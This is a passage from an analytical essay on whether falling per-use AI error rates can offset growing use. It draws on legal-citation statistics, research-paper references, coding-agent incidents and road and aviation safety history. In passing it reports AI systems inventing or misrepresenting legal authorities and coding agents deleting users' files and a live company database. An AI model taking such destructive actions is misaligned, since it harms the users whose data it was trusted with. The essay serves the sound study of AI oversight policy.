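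People without lawyers account for most of the American cases in Vaquill's count (885 of 1,492). Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints (the documents that begin a lawsuit) from American federal courts, 200 from each year. The detector found AI-written text in 1% of complaints from 2023 and 18% from early 2026. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives the shares as 3.5% for 2024 and 10.5% for 2025. Even if the detector makes no mistakes, the true share for 2026 could be anywhere from about 13% to 24%, because the sample for each year is only 200 complaints.

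The detector used by Shah and Levy probably does make some mistakes. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that detectors disproportionately flag writing by non-native English speakers, and that in one study paraphrasing AI text cut detection from 70.3% to 4.6%. Shah and Levy's detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT, so false alarms can hardly explain the rise in flagged complaints. But it could still miss some AI text, which would make the measured level of AI use too low.

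State courts may be receiving more AI-written text. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in over a third of the complaints its researchers examined from Santa Clara County in 2026, compared with almost none in 2022. However, one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers made their own estimate by calibrating detectors on filings from Charlotin's database, where the invented cases are strong evidence of AI use.

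These figures give a rough idea of the missing denominator. Shah and Levy's data cover about 210,000 federal civil cases a year, excluding prisoners' cases. If 18% of complaints contain AI text, that is about 38,000 a year in one part of one country's court system. Charlotin has recorded about 1,400 cases worldwide for the first eleven months of 2026, from all kinds of courts and documents, and Robert quotes him as saying, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Complaints often cite little case law, so most of the 38,000 may never have been at risk of containing invented citations. Even so, either filers catch most invented citations or courts miss many of them.

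### More use, less checking or better detection

Greater use alone can't account for the jump in 2025. American cases involving a lawyer rose about fifteenfold that year, while the share of legal professionals using AI roughly doubled and the share of federal complaints containing AI text tripled. If use tripled, the other three factors together must have grown about fivefold.

Better detection probably explains much of this. Charlotin started the database in April 2025, finds cases partly through referrals, and gave four or five interviews a week for the first six months. Judges and opposing lawyers who had read about invented citations knew to look for them. Charlotin also added earlier cases, but could find only those where a judge had noticed the problem and written about it.

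If American cases involving a lawyer continue at their pace up to 12 October, they will reach about 460 in 2026, which is 2.2 times the 2025 figure. Growth in use alone could explain most of that increase.

The popular explanation for the rise is that people check AI's work less. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* treats the trend as part of a wider problem of people trusting AI's work instead of checking it. Every one of these cases involves a failure to check, but that would explain the rise only if filers now check a smaller share of citations than they used to, and nobody has measured that share over time. Liu and colleagues note that lawyers often tell courts they had no time to check, which would have been just as true in 2023.

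The average filer may also check less because the mix of filers has changed. Someone without a lawyer usually has no subscription to a commercial legal database and may not know that an AI can make up a case. If such people become a larger share of AI users, the uncaught share u rises even if each person is as careful as before. This is not risk compensation, because nobody relaxed in response to a safety gain.

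The decline during 2026, if real, is a good sign. If frequent AI use kept growing at the pace in Law360's surveys, it rose by about a third between the first quarter and the third. Recorded cases fell by 19%, so p × u × d would have fallen by nearly 40%. Better models would lower p, and filers frightened by sanctions would lower u. But d could have fallen too, for instance if judges now find these errors too ordinary to write about.

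It could also have fallen because the errors have become harder to see. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites an American appeals court that said in February that the problem is now often false quotes or false statements of law. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) counts 933 cases, out of 2,203 in the database in October, in which someone cited a real authority for something it does not support.

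Demir also asked models to choose which of several summaries described a cited case, or to answer that none did. When no summary was right, six ordinary language models still chose one 38% to 86% of the time. A lawyer can discover that a case is invented by searching for it for a minute, but has to read a real case to discover that a summary of it is wrong.

Software also finds invented citations more reliably than misrepresented cases. Liu and colleagues planted errors in legal briefs and asked GPT-5, equipped with search tools, to find them. It found every invented citation but only 83% of the misrepresented cases. Claude Code, using a 2026 model, found 94% of the invented citations and 66% of the misrepresented cases. If filers start using such tools, invented citations should become rarer while some misrepresented cases still go unnoticed, and the number of recorded incidents could fall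 faster than the harm.

The database also counts a minor mistake and a disaster as one case each. In the American cases involving lawyers where Vaquill found a dollar figure, the median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, which may include the other side's legal fees. Some of the worst harm has no dollar figure. Charlotin lists a Québec case in which a court annulled an arbitration award because the award relied on nonexistent authorities, and Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in a case where a prosecutor and a judge had relied on invented ones.

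### Invented references in research papers

Research papers allow a better count because it doesn't depend on anyone complaining. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* looked for references that match no known publication and estimated how many there were beyond the number otherwise expected. For August 2025, it estimated 8,140 invented references in PMC, an archive of biomedical papers, plus 3,353 in arXiv, 767 in SSRN and 478 in bioRxiv, three archives of papers that journals have not yet published. The total for the month is about 12,700, assuming no paper appears in more than one archive. The share of papers with at least one invented reference had risen by between 2 and 23 percentage points, depending on the archive.

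This is good evidence that the total rose up to mid-2025, since the method is the same for every month and does not depend on how closely people were looking for errors. The errors were spread over many papers, with a few in each, as expected if ordinary authors accept a model's suggestions without checking all of them. It is much less clear how much damage the errors do, since a fake reference may waste a reader's time or may never mislead anybody.

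### Coding agents and the missing volume

Counts of damage by coding agents have weaknesses similar to those of the court database. The 290 reports described earlier of agents mishandling users' files help explain how files get lost. They can't show whether losses are becoming more common per task, because nobody knows how many tasks agents carried out in total. People are also more likely to report a deleted company database, such as the one Replit's agent destroyed, than an hour spent restoring files from a backup.

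General databases of AI incidents that rely on news coverage are also biased by what journalists choose to report. The press will cover the first agent to delete a live database but may not cover the fiftieth, so the count can level off while losses continue to grow. The count can also jump because journalists have become interested in AI. Counts of complaints that users post online are distorted too, because they grow with the number of users even if each agent behaves exactly as before.

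A developer could avoid most of these problems by publishing a rate of misbehaviour and the number of uses it applies to. Anthropic has published detailed rates, but its 2.4% figure for serious unrequested harm in auto mode covers only sessions that its safety system flagged. That rate would imply 2,400 harmful sessions a month if the system flagged 100,000, and 24,000 if it flagged a million. An estimate of the total would also have to include harmful sessions the system missed.

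### How fast the rate must fall

If the per-use rate halves every year, and checking and severity stay the same, total harm rises once use more than doubles:

| Growth in use each year | Total harm after one year | Total harm after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 75 | 42 |
| 2-fold | 100 | 100 |
| 3-fold | 150 | 338 |

*Total harm starts at 100, and the per-use rate halves every year.*

Law360's figures for frequent use imply 1.7-fold growth in a year, so the rate of bad citations per document would have to fall by at least 43% a year to keep the total from rising. At the growth rate in 8am's survey, it would have to fall by 55%.

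GPT-4o easily met this standard when it replaced GPT-3.5, because its rate of invented citations was about a twentieth as high. GPT-5.1 did not meet it, because its rate rose while use was growing. Harm from invented citations can therefore fall with one model and rise with the next.

### Whether the AI replaces something more dangerous

Driverless taxis such as Waymo's could have more crashes every year and still reduce crashes overall, like the safer freeways described earlier. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and driverless taxis have 1. If the fleet grows from 50 million miles a year to 200 million, its crashes rise from 50 to 200. If people would otherwise have driven all those miles, they would have had 800 crashes, so the taxis prevent 600.

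Some of the miles will be new, because people take extra trips or switch from trains to taxis. If only 40% of the miles replace human driving, human drivers would have had 320 crashes on those miles, so the taxis still prevent 120. The taxis increase crashes only when they replace human driving on less than 25% of their miles. This break-even share is the taxis' crash rate divided by the human one, so safer taxis can generate more new trips before they increase crashes. A fair comparison also needs human crash rates from the same kinds of road, as it does for Tesla's Autopilot.

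When lawyers draft with AI, it mostly replaces human drafting, since someone has to write the brief either way. Liu and colleagues say that invented cases existed before language models but were rare. Their checking software found more than ten human errors in excerpts from briefs of 2012 to 2021, mostly misspelt names, wrong numbers and slightly altered quotations. There was therefore very little of this harm for AI to reduce, and any benefit has to come from cheaper work or fewer mistakes of other kinds.

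Many filings by people without lawyers appear to be new. Shah and Levy found that the share of federal civil cases in which people represent themselves had been about 11% for two decades but reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. *The New Pro Se*, a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings, found nearly the same rise. The growth is greatest in cases that mainly require a clear account of the facts, such as consumer credit disputes, and absent from patent cases, which need an expert. The timing and the types of case are consistent with AI causing the rise, though Shah and Levy do not claim to have shown that it did.

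If AI did cause it, invented citations in these filings are additional harm, and so is some of the extra work for courts. By 2025, docket entries (motions, orders and other steps) in the first 180 days of self-represented cases had risen by 158% per court. But some of the people filing these cases may have had good claims that they could not previously afford to bring. Shah and Levy found little change in how such cases end, which suggests that the new claims are about as strong as the old ones.

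Coding agents both replace human work and add new work. An agent that fixes a fault in a company's software is often doing a job that a programmer would otherwise have done, and the programmer might also have broken something. An agent that builds an app for a person who can't program is doing work that probably would not have happened otherwise. To learn whether replacing programmers' work reduces harm, researchers would need to know how often programmers delete live data or leak confidential files when doing the same tasks.

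## How roads and aviation kept total harm down, and what could do so for AI

Americans drove about 70 times as many miles in 2025 as in 1920, but only about three times as many people died on the roads, because the death rate per mile had fallen by 96%. The 1920 figures come from the Federal Highway Administration's table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). The 2025 figures are early estimates from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026).

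| Year | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths per 100 million miles | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 48 | 25.54 | 12,155 |
| 1930 | 206 | 15.12 | 31,204 |
| 1950 | 458 | 7.24 | 33,186 |
| 1970 | 1,110 | 4.85 | 53,816 |
| 1990 | 2,144 | 2.08 | 44,599 |
| 2010 | 2,967 | 1.11 | 32,999 |
| 2025 | 3,324 | 1.10 | 36,640 |

*Since 1976 the count has included only people who die within 30 days of a crash.*

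Total road deaths rose in every decade from the 1920s to the 1960s, although the rate per mile fell each time. In the 1920s the rate fell by 41%, but driving more than quadrupled. In the 1940s a 34% fall in the rate almost exactly offset a 52% rise in driving. Deaths rose much more in the 1960s, when the rate fell by only 4% and driving grew by 54%. They peaked at 55,600 in 1972, then fell over each of the next four decades.

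Slower growth in driving accounted for about two-thirds of the shift from rising to falling road deaths, and faster safety improvement accounted for the other third. From 1930 to 1970, driving grew by 4.3% a year and deaths per mile driven fell by 2.8% a year, so total deaths rose by 1.4% a year. From 1970 to 2010, driving grew by 2.5% a year and deaths per mile fell by 3.6% a year, so total deaths fell by 1.2% a year. Deaths in 2025 were 11% higher than in 2010, almost entirely because people drove 12% more.

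These totals can't show how much of the extra driving was a response to safer roads, but they help test Wilde's claim that safety measures leave accidents per head unchanged in the long run. Deaths per 100,000 licensed drivers were 51 in 1949 and still 47 in 1972, much as Wilde would expect, but had fallen to 16 by 2010.

### Fewer crashes from more flights

Aviation has done better. Airlines made 1.8 million jet flights in 1965 and 35.2 million in 2025, according to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), yet the number of accidents has fallen from decade to decade.

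Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) provides data for the same two-factor split. Between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025, departures rose by 22% and the rate of fatal accidents fell by 60%. Together, these changes halved the number of fatal accidents, to 31 (1.22 × 0.40 = 0.49). Brooker's *Air Traffic Management Safety Challenges* (2007) reports that an earlier edition counted 89 in about the decade to 2006.

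Deaths can still rise in a year when accidents fall. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, counted four fatal accidents in 2025, down from ten in 2024, as Uniting Aviation's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* reports. But Flight Safety Foundation gives ICAO's death toll as 387, up from 296, because 260 people died in a single Air India crash. In the harm formula, severity more than tripled, from about 30 deaths per fatal accident to 97. (Boeing leaves this crash out of its 31 because its cause was still undetermined.)

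A single year is a poor guide to the trend. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, uses a different count, in which fatal accidents rose from seven to eight in 2025. Over five-year periods, its figures show a clear improvement, from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks* gives the 2012–2016 figure.

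### Safety targets that tighten as traffic grows

A target for the accident rate alone would let deaths grow with traffic, as Brooker points out. European planners have therefore written traffic growth into the target. SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management, aims to reduce risk per flight hour by enough that the yearly number of fatal accidents to which air traffic management contributed does not increase, however much traffic grows. The permitted rate is then the old rate divided by the growth in traffic:

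new rate = old rate ÷ (new traffic ÷ old traffic)

If traffic triples, the accident rate must fall to a third to keep the total from rising. SESAR also has a more ambitious goal, to improve safety tenfold while it expects traffic to triple. Airport Technology, a trade publication, says "tenfold" refers to the risk of collisions and similar events, not the number of accidents. If that means risk per flight, three times the traffic at a tenth of the risk would still reduce the expected number of these events by 70%.

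Crowding makes these targets harder to meet than the division implies. If three times as many planes flew at random through the same airspace, about nine times as many pairs could collide. To keep the number of collisions steady, planners would have to make each encounter nine times safer.

Brooker describes another way to set a target, which is to extend the past decline in the accident rate to the year when a new system will be in use. This keeps the total number of accidents from rising only if the rate has been falling at least as fast as traffic grows. Air travel typically doubled every decade in the 60 years before Brooker wrote, so the accident rate had to halve every decade to offset this growth.

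Aviation has its own form of risk compensation, but planners have to justify it in advance. Air traffic rules set minimum distances between planes so that pilots and controllers have time to correct mistakes. As navigation equipment improved, regulators reduced several of these distances to fit more planes into the same airspace. Above 29,000 feet, for example, they cut the vertical gap from 2,000 feet to 1,000.

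Before such a change, analysts decide how much risk is acceptable, estimate the risk that would follow, and test whether the estimate is sound. In the simplest models, they multiply the frequency of serious navigation errors that take a plane across another's path by the chance that it then passes very close to a plane there. The industry can therefore use up part of a safety gain, but only while the estimated risk stays below the acceptable level.

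The targets are strict. One ICAO target allows 1.5 fatal aircraft accidents from mid-air collisions per 100 million hours of cruising flight in controlled airspace, and a fatal collision between two airliners counts as two accidents. The jets in Boeing's count flew 78.3 million hours in 2025. Even if they had spent all those hours cruising in controlled airspace, the target would have allowed only about 1.2 such accidents. If flying hours tripled, the same rate would allow about 3.5 a year, so planners who wanted no increase would have to lower the target to 0.5 per 100 million hours.

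Only two of the 89 fatal accidents Brooker mentions were mid-air collisions, far too few to check a model against. Analysts therefore have to rely on more frequent events, such as navigation errors, but Brooker warns that collecting all the data they need may be difficult or impossible.

An AI developer could do the same by setting a ceiling on the estimated total harm from an agent's tasks and relaxing approval requirements only while the estimate stays below it. But the developer would have to improve safety much faster than aviation did. If use grew 4.6-fold in a year, Epoch AI's estimate of growth in the world's capacity to run agents, harm per task would have to halve every five or six months to keep total harm from rising. Aviation had about ten years for each halving.

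### Measures that are hard to offset

Limits on exposure or access work by removing people's freedom to take more risk when technology gets safer. An airline that buys better navigation equipment can't decide for itself to fly closer to other planes. An agent that can read a live database but not change it can't delete it, however much its users trust it. In Trammell's model, a cap on capability has the same effect, so any further safety work raises the chance of survival. But the limit has to apply to whatever would otherwise grow. A cap on the number of tasks does little if users respond by making each task ten times as long.

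Users are also unlikely to offset protection they don't notice, since Leonard Evans found no measurable response to safety changes that drivers could not see. A software company could quietly keep copies of files that an agent deletes. But the developer would still know about the copies and might give the agent more powerful tools because of them. Trammell recommends safety work that people will underestimate, but concedes that a developer usually has to know about a new safety technique to use it. Secrecy also deprives people of accurate information they need to decide which tasks to hand over.

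Some protections work whether or not anyone is paying attention, so automation complacency can't weaken them. Electronic stability control is an example on the road, and the automatic checker in Claude Code is a partial counterpart for AI. A delay before a deletion becomes permanent also helps because, like the distance kept between planes, it leaves time to correct a mistake. These measures don't stop people from giving the agent more work or more access, so they keep down the uncaught share, u, better than they keep down total harm.

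Publishing total harm beside the rate reveals growth that the rate conceals, though it doesn't directly restrain anyone. American road deaths per mile fell in every decade from 1920 to 1970, while yearly deaths more than quadrupled. An AI developer could publish its estimated total harm each month beside the rate. Benchmark scores are no substitute for these figures. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that such scores describe only the model and cannot by themselves establish that the whole system, including the software, staff and procedures around the model, is safe.

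Trammell also advises safety researchers, all else being equal, to favour a system of medium capability that its developer would deploy anyway over a more powerful one that the developer is holding back out of fear. Making the medium system safer reduces harm and changes little else, whereas making the more powerful one safer may lead to its release. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5, for example, allowed the company to give the public a model it would otherwise have withheld.

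Trammell acknowledges that this advice has limits. If most safety researchers already work on models that are close to release, someone who works on later ones is less likely to duplicate their efforts. A powerful model may also be released whether or not it is safe, and safety work on it would then be very valuable.

### Loosening oversight in stages

In October 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI from the company Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), oversight loosens as the trial grows. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can prescribe only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

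The early stages provide evidence about the error rate but don't lower it. If later reviews come too late to prevent harm, mistakes that physicians used to catch will reach patients once advance approval ends, even if the AI is as good as before. Ending advance approval is justified only if the error rate is low enough to accept without the physician's help.

A hundred patients are too few to establish that. An AI with a 1% error rate has a 37% chance of getting through 100 patients without an error, but less than a 1% chance of getting through 500. Even after 500 flawless cases, the error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%. The weekly samples are therefore important to the design, as is the short list of treatments, which limits the damage while there is still little evidence.

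A good record in one setting may not carry over to another, so each extension to riskier work needs its own trial. *Unsafe at any AUC* gives the example of Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence that it was safe. But the airliner's version differed in ways that pilots did not know about, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Similarly, an AI's success in prescribing acne creams would be a weak argument for letting it prescribe drugs with dangerous side effects.

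### Keeping people for the most serious decisions

Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems, even when the automatic checker is on. This focuses human attention on the actions that could do the most harm. Under 1% of actions on Anthropic's public API appeared irreversible, so a person reviewing only those would see a small fraction of the total.

Fewer prompts should also mean less fatigue. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so reviewers would still need a clear explanation of what the action will do and enough time to consider it. The policy also depends on software recognising serious actions, because nobody will review one that it misclassifies as routine.

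### A waiting period before the next model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a delay at a different point. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law that would make the leading AI companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

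Such a wait delays one especially consequential use while evaluators learn how the model behaves. Anthropic's own experience supports this, because its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed worrying behaviour that appeared only in long working sessions. Another reason to wait is that, in Trammell's model, the benefit of safety work lasts at least until developers respond to it. A legal requirement would also help with competition. A company that waits alone may lose its lead, but if the rule binds every rival equally, each loses much less by waiting.

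But a delay alone won't reveal a problem. Some of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in the summer had gone unnoticed for months, so a 60-day wait could have ended before anyone found them. The delay would be most useful if evaluators spent it running the model in realistic conditions and searching the records closely, and if the law let them extend it when they found something serious.

### The cost of holding back

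All these restrictions can do harm if the system they hold back is better than what people use instead. Suppose, with invented figures, that doctors make a harmful error for 2% of patients and an AI for 1%. If a state delays the AI for 10,000 patients and doctors treat all of them, the doctors make 200 errors instead of the AI's 100. If doctors have time for only half of the patients, they make 100 errors, as many as the AI would have made treating everyone, but 5,000 people go untreated.

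Human review can also make decisions worse, as it did when recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study overruled good advice. Requiring a person's approval is a safeguard only if that person catches more errors than they introduce.

A ceiling on harm from one technology has a similar weakness. A strict enough limit on aviation accidents could force airlines to cancel flights, leading some passengers to travel by road instead. Flying has caused few deaths per kilometre compared with other ways of travelling, according to Brooker's figures for Great Britain. A better target would also count the harm the technology prevents elsewhere. For AI, this requires knowing how often people make errors when doing the same work.

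The objection is weaker against Amodei's proposal than against delaying a medical tool, because a company could still let customers use a model while it waited to build the next one with that model. The drawback is that better models would arrive later. The objection is also weaker where a single failure could do irreversible damage to many people, because an AI could make fewer errors than a person and still cause a much larger loss.
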